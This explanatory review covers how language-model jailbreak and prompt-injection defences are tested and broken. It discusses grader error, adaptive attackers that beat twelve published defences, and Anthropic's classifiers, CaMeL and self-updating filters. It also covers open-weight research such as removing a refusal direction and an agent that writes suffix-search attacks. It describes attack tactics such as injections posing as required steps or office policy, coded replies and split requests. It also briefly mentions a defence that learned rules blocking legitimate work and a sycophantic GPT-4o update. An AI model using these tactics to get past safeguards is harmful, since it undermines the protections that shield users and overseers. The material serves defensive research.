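| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

Even the best of these graders can badly distort the result for a strong defence. Suppose that an attack really succeeds in 5% of attempts and that Llama-3-70B grades the replies with the error rates in the table. The measured success rate is

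0.945 × 0.05 + 0.116 × 0.95 ≈ 0.16

or about three times the true rate, because most of the apparent successes are harmless replies. Searching for set phrases would give 66%. For a weak defence, with a true rate of 60%, Llama-3-70B would give an accurate 61%, but Llama Guard would give only 27%. False alarms may be rarer on ordinary test data, which contains fewer harmless replies chosen to look harmful. Still, when a defence stops nearly everything, people should read the few replies that the grader has marked as successes.

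Later comparisons give mixed evidence on how far to trust model graders. *GuidedBench* (2025) reports that two experts agreed on 93% of 700 replies, while three language models agreed with one or other of the experts on 89% to 97%, so the models were about as consistent as people. In *MultiBreak* (2026), however, switching between two graders changed the measured success rate by about 30% for two of the target models. Llama Guard also erred in the opposite direction there, marking many harmless answers as unsafe, though this may have been a different version. A grader's good record on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that it will do well on another.

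Attackers and designers can also exploit a grader's mistakes, deliberately or by accident. Several of the attack papers that Mazeika and colleagues reviewed used the same grader to optimise their attack and to measure its success. HarmBench first tests graders on replies that refuse and then comply anyway, harmless paragraphs picked at random, and harmful text unrelated to the request. Many commonly used graders failed these tests.

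### Attack budgets and human attackers

A success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models attack other models in 21 scenarios, with the attackers revising their approach after each reply. Against the same defending models, the attackers succeeded in 0–1% of contests in the first round and 7.9–16.8% over 15 rounds. A success rate therefore means little unless researchers also report the number of attempts.

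The team also found that three attacking models together discovered 1.7 to 2.2 times as many successful inputs as the best one alone, although they used three times as many contests. In human red-teaming competitions, many people with different ideas likewise attack the same target. Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve defences with both human and automated attackers, and argue that any comprehensive evaluation of a language-model defence should include human red-teaming. Competition results can date quickly, however. Croce and colleagues point out that the image contests at the NeurIPS conference in 2017 and 2018 had fixed deadlines, so they covered only the best defences at the time.

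A small team of experts can make a test much stronger, even without a competition. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues tested four leading models for the research organisation FAR.AI (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They built jailbreaks by combining techniques from a pool of 67 known ones, choosing 1,000 combinations at random and 500 with guidance from experts. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five dangerous subject areas. On xAI's Grok 4.5, 6% of the random combinations (63) and 77% of the expert-guided ones (385) were universal. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2% (18) and 46% (231) were. The experts used the same pool of techniques, so their advantage came from knowing which ones to combine.

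### Automated attackers and minimum standards

Testing would be much cheaper if AI agents could do the experts' work. AutoAdvExBench measures how close they are to doing so, using 51 real implementations of image defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent receives the defence's code, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images, and must write a program that alters the images. The agent breaks the defence if the altered images cut accuracy to less than half its original level. A program can measure the changes and check the labels, so no person has to grade the results.

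In the version that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published that July, the best combination of agents broke 87% of the simplified defences but only 37% of the real ones. The best single model on the real defences, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of them. The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13%, although the two models were almost equal on the simplified defences. In earlier tests, agents often could not get the original code into a form that an attack could use. The July scores are more than a year old, and newer models may well do better. *Claudini* (2026) already proposes automated attack research as the minimum test for any defence.

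FAR.AI has proposed a different minimum standard for commercial models, under which no readily available jailbreak should reliably produce usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Timm and colleagues also estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by random search would cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A cost estimate is more useful to a company than a success rate, because the company can compare it with what an attacker stands to gain. But the standard leaves out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, so the true cost could be lower.

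FAR.AI's standard has no official status. Government guidance includes the 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A shared taxonomy helps testers describe a threat model in the same terms, but it does not set how much attack effort a defence should survive.

### What a failed attack can establish

FAR.AI's tests found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one for either model, if one exists, would cost at least $14,000.

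A random sample of 1,000 combinations can miss universal jailbreaks if they are rare. If 0.3% of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, the sample would miss every one with probability 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The 67 techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% would be over 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The 500 expert attempts also failed, which makes that many unlikely, but neither test rules out a few thousand. Timm and colleagues say that the result "does not guarantee security". It does show that these two models are harder to jailbreak by this method than the other two.

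A failed attack is stronger evidence for a defence when the same attack has broken comparable defences, when the results pass the sanity checks, and when the attackers knew how the defence worked and had time to adapt. Repeated failures by independent teams strengthen the evidence further, and they are the main reason to trust adversarial training. Carlini and colleagues note that even a mathematical proof usually covers only the images that someone has certified. They also counted about ten papers proposing defences for every one that re-tested earlier proposals, so a defence may remain unbroken because nobody else has attacked it.

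## Do language-model defences hold against attackers who adapt?

Most published defences do not. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations attacked twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They got past all twelve and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. Two other approaches have a better record. Anthropic keeps attacking and rebuilding a set of filters around its models, and a design called CaMeL limits what an injected instruction can do instead of trying to detect it.

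### One loop and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues tested defences without needing a new attack. They describe most successful attacks on language models as a loop in which the attacker proposes some inputs, scores how close each came to the goal, selects the best ones, and updates the method for proposing the next batch. The team ran this loop in four ways and, for each defence, chose the attacks it thought most likely to work.

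The gradient attack was GCG, which searches by swapping one token at a time. The team considers gradient attacks on text unreliable and used GCG on only one defence.

In the reinforcement-learning version, a language model without safety training attacked the defended system over five rounds. In each round, it wrote an attack, then read the system's response and a score. It completed 32 of these five-round sessions for each task, and a training procedure adjusted its weights to favour attacks that scored well. The team also gave the model the methods section of the paper describing the defence.

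In the search version, Google's Gemini-2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts, eight at a time, without any change to its weights. Another model graded the results from 1 to 10. The program kept a varied pool of good attempts to avoid getting stuck refining one idea, and stopped after 800 queries to the target.

The fourth kind of attacker was human. More than 500 people competed online for $20,000 in prizes by writing injections and watching the agent's reasoning and actions as it read them.

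### How the twelve defences failed

Three of the defences add wording to the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material to keep the model on task. Against the fixed injections in AgentDojo, attack success with these two defences was as low as 1%, but the search attack raised it above 95%. One successful injection presented the malicious task as a step the agent had to complete before the user's request, so repeating the request did not help. The third defence, RPO, uses an optimised prompt to prevent jailbreaks. It failed 98% of the time against the reinforcement learning attack and 96% of the time against GCG.

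Three more defences rely on training. Circuit Breakers, which disrupts a model's internal representations of harmful text, failed every time on HarmBench. The search attack raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign on AgentDojo from a reported 2% to 96%. StruQ failed in every case tested, usually because the injected text imitated instructions from the system's operator. Nasr and colleagues point out that training against a fixed set of attacks had also failed for image classifiers.

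Another four defences are filters that screen what the model reads or writes. Three let through more than 90% of the search attacks when guarding Gemini-2.5 Pro, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. Many of the successful injections read like routine office policy, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also reject a lot of ordinary text.

The last two defences depend on the attacker not knowing something. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under examination, and treats the text as hostile if the model fails. The reinforcement-learning attacker found wording that let the model pass this test but changed its real task, so that a model asked to judge the sentiment of a message judged whether it was spam. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the agent repeats any of its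 actions, MELON attributes them to the material the agent read. The search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B without any knowledge of how the defence worked. An attacker with full knowledge wrote injections that told the agent to behave normally when summarising, and succeeded 95% of the time. This is expected under Kerckhoffs's principle, since MELON's secret is part of its design and an attacker can read about it.

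The table shows AgentDojo results for the defences the team tested on the same two models. The second column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed with no attack.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks, Gemini-2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini-2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini-2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
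| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI Detector | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

Spotlighting barely helped Gemini-2.5 Pro even against the fixed attack. The 1% result came from MetaSecAlign's model, which was already trained against injections and had a 5% attack success rate without the added prompt. PIGuard did best on Gemini-2.5 Pro, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even with no defence, so testing only that attack on that model could not have shown a designer whether a defence worked.

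### People against automated search

The competition and the search attack overlapped in 29 scenarios, each pairing a defence with a model. In every scenario at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who tried every scenario, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. An automated attacker was therefore already about as good as a dedicated individual in 2025, but not as good as a large group.

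MELON failed against the crowd, but it made attacks in one scenario much more laborious, which the success rates don't show. In that scenario, which used Gemini-2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of the submissions worked without a defence and 0.4% worked with MELON. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 9 tries on average without a defence and 250 with MELON. Spotlighting had no such benefit in a scenario with the smaller Gemini-2.5 Flash, where the share of successful submissions rose from 28.8% without a defence to 43.7% with Spotlighting. Each of these figures comes from a single pair of tasks.

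The study has other limits. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers large computing budgets, so the study shows whether the defences could be broken but not how hard that was. Their search attack also received the filters' confidence scores, which a real attacker would rarely see. They reused each original paper's test where they could, so a 96% on one benchmark can't be compared with a 100% on another to rank two defences. They did check the successful attacks by hand, which was necessary because their reinforcement-learning attacker had learned to raise its score against StruQ by repeating a phrase.

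### The argument that the field is making no progress

Rando and colleagues had already made a pessimistic case in a 2025 position paper, which they later retitled "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress". They argue that a decade of work left even image robustness mostly unsolved, and that the equivalent problems for large language models (LLMs) are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate.

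Harm has no formal definition, and Rando and colleagues say that using another language model to judge it is circular. It is also unclear which attacks should count. For example, a user who pastes in a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it gets a harmful output but learns nothing from it.

Without a precise goal or a limit on the attacker, designers cannot prove that a defence works, and nobody can state how secure it is. Defences are also hard to evaluate because companies change closed models without announcing it. An attack that worked in March may fail in June because of a better defence, a patch for that one prompt, or an unrelated update. Even human judges can be unreliable, since someone without expertise cannot tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

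This is a strong argument about measurement, but it supports the paper's title less well, because researchers who cannot measure progress well also have trouble showing that there has been none. The abstract makes the more careful claim that another decade of work "may be failing to produce meaningful progress". The twelve broken defences are not independent confirmation, since Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr worked on both papers.

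Some practical problems are also narrower than the ones Rando and colleagues describe. A company that wants to keep its model from giving detailed help with chemical weapons can write a list of test questions, count how many an attacker gets the model to answer, and record how much work the attacker needed. Manufacturers similarly rate safes by how many minutes they withstand a skilled burglar with tools, and the rating does not mean that a safe cannot be opened.

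Making attacks harder is useful when attackers give up or when the defender notices them trying. It is less useful when the first successful attacker can publish the method, because everyone else can then use it without the same effort until the defender responds.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's filters are designed to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on most or all of the forbidden questions in a subject. According to the company's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), staff first write a "constitution", a list of principles that separates allowed content, such as recipes for mustard, from forbidden content, such as recipes for mustard gas. Claude then generates many example prompts and replies of both kinds, and the developers have these translated and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks. The developers use these examples to train an input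 classifier, which checks the user's prompt, and an output classifier, which checks the model's reply as it appears and can stop it partway through. The accompanying research paper, also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), explains that the input classifier can catch attempts to get around the output classifier.

Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype defence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run, so the result is only weak evidence that a defence practical enough for a company to sell would hold up as well.

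A revised version of the classifiers was more practical. On 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It used 23.7% more compute and raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The prompts were a fixed set, though, so this test did not measure how well the classifiers hold up against attackers who adapt.

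In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public for a week. Its defences withstood attacks for the first five days. By the end, four of the 339 participants had obtained answers to all eight questions. One of the four used a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal, and another used one it judged borderline. The four's methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing suspicious words with harmless ones. The participants spent about 3,700 hours in total, and Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000.

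Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier to beat than a real system. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in practice it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them. Both points are reasonable, but they concern how difficult an attack is, and the demonstration showed that an attack was possible.

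### The second generation of filters

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two general weaknesses found in further tests at Anthropic. Attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and have the model reassemble it. They could also get the model to answer in coded language that looked harmless when a classifier checked only the reply.

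These attacks made the model less useful. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. An attacker who gets past the filters may get worse answers, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find one that reduces accuracy less.

The team's solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt that produced it. Coded language is easier to recognise beside the request that set up the code. But this classifier needed about 50% more compute than the older pair.

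To reduce the cost, the team put a cheaper classifier in front. It examines everything and passes anything suspicious to the better one. Because a false alarm at this stage only triggers a second look, the cheap classifier can be oversensitive without annoying users. Suppose it costs a third as much as the better classifier and passes on 10% of the traffic. The average cost per exchange is

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43

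or less than half the cost of running the better classifier on everything. With newer models and more efficient software, the total saving was a factor of 5.4.

The final version replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe, which reuses numbers that the guarded model has already computed. If hₜ is the list of internal activations at token t, the probe multiplies each by a learned weight and adds them up:

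zₜ = w · hₜ + b

A high zₜ indicates harmful content. During training, the team averaged this score over a window of consecutive tokens before converting it into a probability, so that one odd token could not cause a whole reply to be flagged. If nine tokens in a ten-token window score −4 and one scores 8, the average is −2.8 and the probability of harm is about 6%. The odd token alone would have given more than 99.9%. Anything the probe flags goes to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier.

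The table summarises the human tests of both generations. In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, a jailbreak counted as universal if it got the model to answer all eight questions at least half as fully as a model without safeguards would.

| System | Attackers' effort | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2024–25 | over 3,000 hours | none |
| Public demonstration, 2025 | about 3,700 hours | one, plus one borderline |
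| Older pair of classifiers, retested | 695,000 queries | four, after 27 hours on average |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 queries | one, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 queries | none in the bounty |
| Final version with probes | over 1,700 hours | none |

Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and what Cunningham and colleagues call substantial effort. So only the prototype and the final version are without a reported universal jailbreak, and the final version has had less testing than the demonstration.

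The evidence that each version is harder to break than the last is weaker than one might expect from the number of queries. Cunningham and colleagues also counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", which let attackers get answers to more than five of the eight questions. They found 13 in the older pair, about one per 53,000 queries, and 2 in the exchange classifier, about one per 113,000. But if the two systems were equally weak and the 15 discoveries were spread randomly across the queries, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer about a quarter of the time. The participants also estimated their own hours, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

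The savings in computation are much clearer. The final version needs less than one-fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier. If the older pair still added about 24% to total computation, the final version would add about 1%. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial that did not affect users. Unlike PIGuard, these filters hardly disturb ordinary users, though this is easier because they cover a much narrower range of content.

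### Hours of expert work per jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, provides evidence from outside the companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of leading models since November 2023. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) described models for which the time needed to find a jailbreak had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described this as a roughly 40-fold improvement for universal jailbreaks between model generations, but noted that every system tested was still vulnerable.

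The improvement was uneven. In the same talk, Davies reported that jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, against 10 minutes for other harmful content. An offensive reply posted by a user a few hours after a chatbot's launch therefore doesn't show that its protection against weapons requests is weak. Davies and his colleagues took about half an hour to break some companies' latest models and about five hours to break others. More capable models were not much harder to break, and scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes the gains to companies deliberately investing in protection against a few kinds of misuse.

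Seven hours is a day's work for a specialist, so these safeguards would not stop a determined group that includes one. They may stop people who lack the skill or patience. The 40-fold rise is more impressive because the small team of experts who produced the measurements also improves its methods. The measurements do not show how long a beginner would take or whether a beginner would succeed.

### CaMeL and the limits on injected text

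CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, is designed so that, for many tasks, injected text cannot change what an agent does, even if the model accepts all of it as true.

The system turns the user's request into a plan, written as a short program, before it reads any outside material. If a user asks for a summary of today's emails, the plan is to fetch the emails, summarise them and show the result. One email may contain an instruction to forward everything to a stranger, but the plan has no forwarding step, and reading the email cannot add one.

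Some plans include a risky action. If the user asks the agent to send a report to the address given in a document, an attacker who can edit the document can change the address. CaMeL therefore checks each action before carrying it out. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that these checks depend on where the data came from and on the context. A rule could allow the agent to send the report to an address the user typed, but require confirmation for one that came from the document. An ordinary sandbox is cruder, because once it permits email, an injection can make the agent send private data in a plausible message.

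This protection does not depend on recognising the attack, so rewording the injection does not help the attacker. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their automated tests because the attack was guaranteed to fail in most of their scenarios. They recommend testing such designs on tasks where the agent's next step depends on what it reads. Five members of the team had helped design CaMeL, so a test by outsiders would be especially valuable.

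CaMeL does not guarantee protection against false information. An email with the wrong meeting date can still produce a wrong summary, because the plan allows the agent to read and summarise it. The checks are also only as good as the rules people write for them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that the programs use a restricted form of Python, whose flexible features make it hard to prove in advance how information will flow.

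The larger drawback is reduced usefulness. An agent cannot fully plan a request such as "do whatever my manager's email asks" before reading the email. Nasr and colleagues say that designs of this kind suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce what an agent can do. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) tested DRIFT, a related design that also isolates untrusted material, on an agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On AgentDojo, DRIFT cut attack success from 49.0% to 3.7%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell only from 89.7% to 86.6%. On AgentDyn, a benchmark meant to better reflect changing real-world conditions, it cut attack success from 33.0% to 2.1%, but completed tasks fell from 73.3% to 28.3%. These tests used fixed attacks, and CaMeL's own figures could differ. For a company whose agents do predictable work, the loss of usefulness may still be acceptable.

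### Defences that update after each attack

Filters and training usually stay fixed while attackers keep learning. Anthropic closes some of this gap manually, since it can revise the constitution and retrain the classifiers when a new kind of jailbreak appears. It also pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks. When a bounty programme ended in May 2025, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) invited the participants to attack the classifiers protecting Claude Opus 4. Its continuing *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* seeks universal jailbreaks of its deployed systems.

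Knowing why an attack worked makes it easier to repair the weakness. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, used AI agents to find conditions that made coding agents vulnerable, such as carrying out a privileged action without checking who had authorised it. They then wrote a patch for each type of condition. Together, the patches lowered attack success from about 76% to 35%. The team measured this with attacks prepared before the patches existed, so attackers who adapted to the patches would probably do better.

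Self-Evolving Defense, proposed by Le and colleagues, makes repairs automatically, without changing the model's weights. After each task, a judge model reads the full record of what the agent did. If the judge finds harm, the system writes a rule describing the warning signs and the right response. It files this rule with related ones and combines similar rules into more general versions. For each new request, it retrieves the most relevant rules and adds them to the agent's instructions.

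Le and colleagues tested this with two existing attacks that revise their prompts after each reply. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate fell from 98% to 17.8%, while four other defences left it between 80% and 98%. X-Teaming's success rate fell from 50% to 7.8%. The gains were smaller on models that were already more resistant, such as Kimi K3, where AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate fell from 19.4% to 10.4%.

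In one run of 100 harmful requests, AutoDAN-Turbo broke the undefended model on 98, usually within three or four rounds. With the defence, it succeeded on 10, taking a median of 11.5 rounds. The earliest requests got through while the defence's memory was still empty, and the defence learned from those attacks to protect against later ones. Another test used X-Teaming against GLM-5.2 to measure how much continued learning mattered. Attack success was 23.4% with no defence, 13.4% when the rules stopped changing after the first 100 requests, and 9.4% when they kept changing, so most of the benefit came from the early rules.

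These tests used a fixed number of queries, and neither attack was designed to beat a defence that learns. Le and colleagues acknowledge that an attack unlike any earlier one may not match a stored rule. Using the same model as both agent and judge is another weakness, because an attack that gets past both leaves no record for the defence to learn from.

The system can also learn mistaken rules. Some legitimate tasks in the tests involved steps that looked harmful, such as paying an investigator through a hidden web service. The judge marked them as harmful, and the resulting rules blocked similar legitimate work. An attacker could try to cause such mistakes deliberately, filling the memory with rules that make the agent useless. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, identify the general difficulty with self-modifying systems as controlling which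 changes they keep.

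## What can security researchers do with open weights that they cannot do without them?

Some of the most successful attacks on language models, including those by human contestants, require only the ability to send text and read the response. The research case for open weights therefore depends on work that researchers cannot do with that access alone. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight only if the weights come with a description of its architecture and enough code to compute the probability of every possible next token.

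*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) compared how scientists used models in 258 papers that needed a model's weights and 137 that used closed models. Researchers with closed models did almost nothing except prompt them. Of the papers that needed weights, 67% trained a model further, 27% examined its inner workings and 16% modified it in some other way.

### Gradients

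GCG searches for jailbreak suffixes by swapping tokens, and it uses gradients to choose which swaps to test. Testing every possible swap would take 1,250 times as many model evaluations per step. Zou and colleagues could compute the gradients because they developed the attack on models that anyone can download.

Gradients matter less for breaking language models than for breaking image classifiers, however, and Nasr and colleagues used GCG, a gradient-based attack, on only one of the twelve defences they attacked. The case for gradients is stronger for models that also accept images, since an attacker can change pixels in small steps. Miller and colleagues describe a study in which researchers used white-box access to craft images that controlled such a model's output more than 80% of the time. One image extracted information from the conversation the model was processing.

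### Internal activations

In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues looked inside 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, to find out what happens when a model refuses a request. The team recorded the models' activations for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = average of h over harmful requests − average of h over harmless requests

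Here h is the list of activations at a particular layer and position in the text. The result, r, is a direction, and the team tested candidates from different layers to find the one that best controlled refusal. They then removed this direction from the activations as the model ran:

h′ = h − (h · r̂) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. Suppose that each list has only two numbers, and that the averages are (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. Then r is (3, 4) and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). For a new request with activations (5, 5), the component along r̂ is 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r̂ at all.

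*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reported that removing one direction from models' activations largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The second result makes it unlikely that removing the direction had merely damaged the models in some general way. The paper's title may be too strong, since Tom Wollschläger and colleagues reported in 2025 that several independent directions can control refusal. They also needed the models' activations to show this.

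The finding also helped explain earlier attacks. The work on GCG had shown that adversarial suffixes work, but not what they do inside the model. Arditi and colleagues examined one small model and found that a suffix of the kind GCG produces suppressed the refusal direction.

Staff at an AI company can study a closed model in the same way. The probe in Anthropic's latest filters reads the activations of the model it protects, and Cunningham and colleagues could build it because they had access to those activations. Outsiders can attack the finished filter but cannot examine the activations it depends on.

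### Changing the weights

A researcher who thinks part of a model produces a behaviour can test this by altering that part. Miller and colleagues describe a team in Singapore that examined the layers of Llama-2 and Mistral models, identified several that seemed critical for safety, and edited them to improve the models' resistance to jailbreaks.

Circuit Breakers also required access to the weights, because its training changes a model's internal representations. Schwinn's attack on it required the same access, because it altered embeddings directly. With open weights, researchers could run both experiments without persuading a company to host them.

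Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model, meaning train it further on their own examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this as a level of access between ordinary prompting and downloadable weights. OpenAI's service, as Miller and colleagues describe it, accepted a file of up to 512 megabytes and let users adjust a few settings. Users could see how the loss and accuracy changed, but not what had changed inside the model, and they could not use their own training method. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that even with this limited access, several studies showed that further training can bring out harmful behaviour.

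In 2025, Sizhe Chen and colleagues released Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, so that other researchers could attack it. They started from Meta's Llama models and gave untrusted material, such as the text of a web page, its own marked place in the input, separate from the user's request. They then trained the model to prefer answers to the user's request over answers to instructions planted in the untrusted material. Companies had already built similar defences into commercial models but had not released the methods or weights. Chen and colleagues argued that attacks and defences improve faster when researchers can work on both openly.

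Nasr and colleagues successfully attacked the released model. This counts against the defence, but the release was meant to produce this kind of result.

### A fixed copy

Experiments are hard to repeat on a model that keeps changing. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with a game in which a model must keep a key secret. They made 1,000 attempts on each version of several OpenAI models, using the same 16 types of attack. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.63% of attempts, and the next version in 16.11%. A researcher who tested an old attack before the update and a new one after it could credit the new attack with an increase of about 11 percentage points that came from the update.

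Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models from leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 53 did not identify the model precisely enough for others to repeat the work, and none of the 53 mentioned the problem.

A version number helps only while the company still offers that version. Miller and colleagues point out that nobody can replicate a finding on a closed model once its developer retires the model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues cite this as an advantage of closed models, since a company cannot recall an open one. The withdrawal also removed the evidence for anyone studying how the fault arose.

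Open weights let researchers use an exact copy of a model, but they still have to say which copy they used. People often run open models in compressed form, with each weight stored at lower precision. When Evertz and colleagues tested two 8-bit versions of CodeLlama-7B from different sources, the attacks succeeded 14.29% of the time on one and 63.27% on the other.

Researchers also cannot repeat a model's training from its weights alone. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, although some of them work for Z.AI, which releases open models. None of the eight model families that Miller and colleagues examined came with its original training data. A researcher who finds a weakness in one of these models may therefore be unable to trace it to the text that caused it. A few fully open models, such as OLMo, do provide their training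 data.

### No need for permission

Security researchers can run an open model on their own computers, where no company can suspend their access, though a licence may still limit what they are allowed to do. Companies that provide closed models control who may use them, and their terms usually forbid tests that security researchers need to run. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 proposal by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, reported that some researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action if they tested models or published their findings.

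Freedom to test a model is most useful when the model is close to the best available. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release allowed independent safety research on a system near the frontier. They cite estimates that leading open models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. Tse and colleagues add that tests on an open model can be more realistic because attackers will use the same public tools as the testers.

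### Claudini

*Claudini*, published in March 2026 and later revised, relied on open weights at every stage. It gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the code and results of 33 earlier attacks, a script that scored new ones by the same loss that GCG minimises, and a fixed amount of computation for each trial. The agent had to write a better algorithm for finding adversarial suffixes. In each round it read the earlier results, wrote a new algorithm in Python, ran it on a cluster of processors and checked the score. The loop ran without people, though they could step in if the agent cheated or got stuck.

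The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that reads a message and judges whether it breaks a safety policy. Each algorithm used a single harmful request to optimise a 30-token suffix meant to make the model skip its reasoning and pass a dangerous message as safe. The team then measured success on 40 other requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best earlier method, a refinement of GCG, got 47.5% of them past the filter. The agent's best algorithms from two independent runs got 75% and 80% past it.

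The earlier method did better on the request used for optimising, with a loss of 0.02 against 0.13 for the agent's best algorithm. On the new requests, the earlier method's loss was 0.91 and the agent's was 0.23, which suggests that the earlier method fitted its suffix too closely to one request.

In the second experiment, the agent developed algorithms to make three small open models output ten random tokens. Random tokens have no meaning to exploit, so an algorithm has to be good at searching. The team switched to a new model whenever progress stalled, to favour algorithms that would work on many models.

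The researchers then tested the resulting algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, the larger version of the defended model. It is about ten times the size of the three small models, comes from a different family, and had been trained to resist injections, a kind of attack the agent had never attempted. Each injection had to make the model print the word "Hacked" instead of answering the user. The agent's best algorithm succeeded on all 50 instructions, while the best earlier algorithm succeeded on 82%, even after a conventional program had tuned its settings. The agent's success rate on the 8-billion-parameter version was 84%. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, wrote an algorithm that reached 92% on that version and 100% on the larger one.

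Each attack reused the algorithm from the small models but not the suffixes. It computed gradients on Meta-SecAlign itself, so the same procedure would not run on a closed model.

The improvement also varied by model. Averaged over five models, the two best algorithms from Opus 4.6 had a loss of 1.85 on random text, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned earlier method. On Llama-2-7B, however, both did slightly worse than plain GCG. The team had removed any jailbreak-specific parts of the older methods, so these losses reflect only how well each method searches.

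The agent mostly combined pieces of published attacks and adjusted their settings, and it found little that was fundamentally new. The library of earlier code was therefore very valuable. When the team gave the agent only GCG and an internet connection, its best loss on one model was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library.

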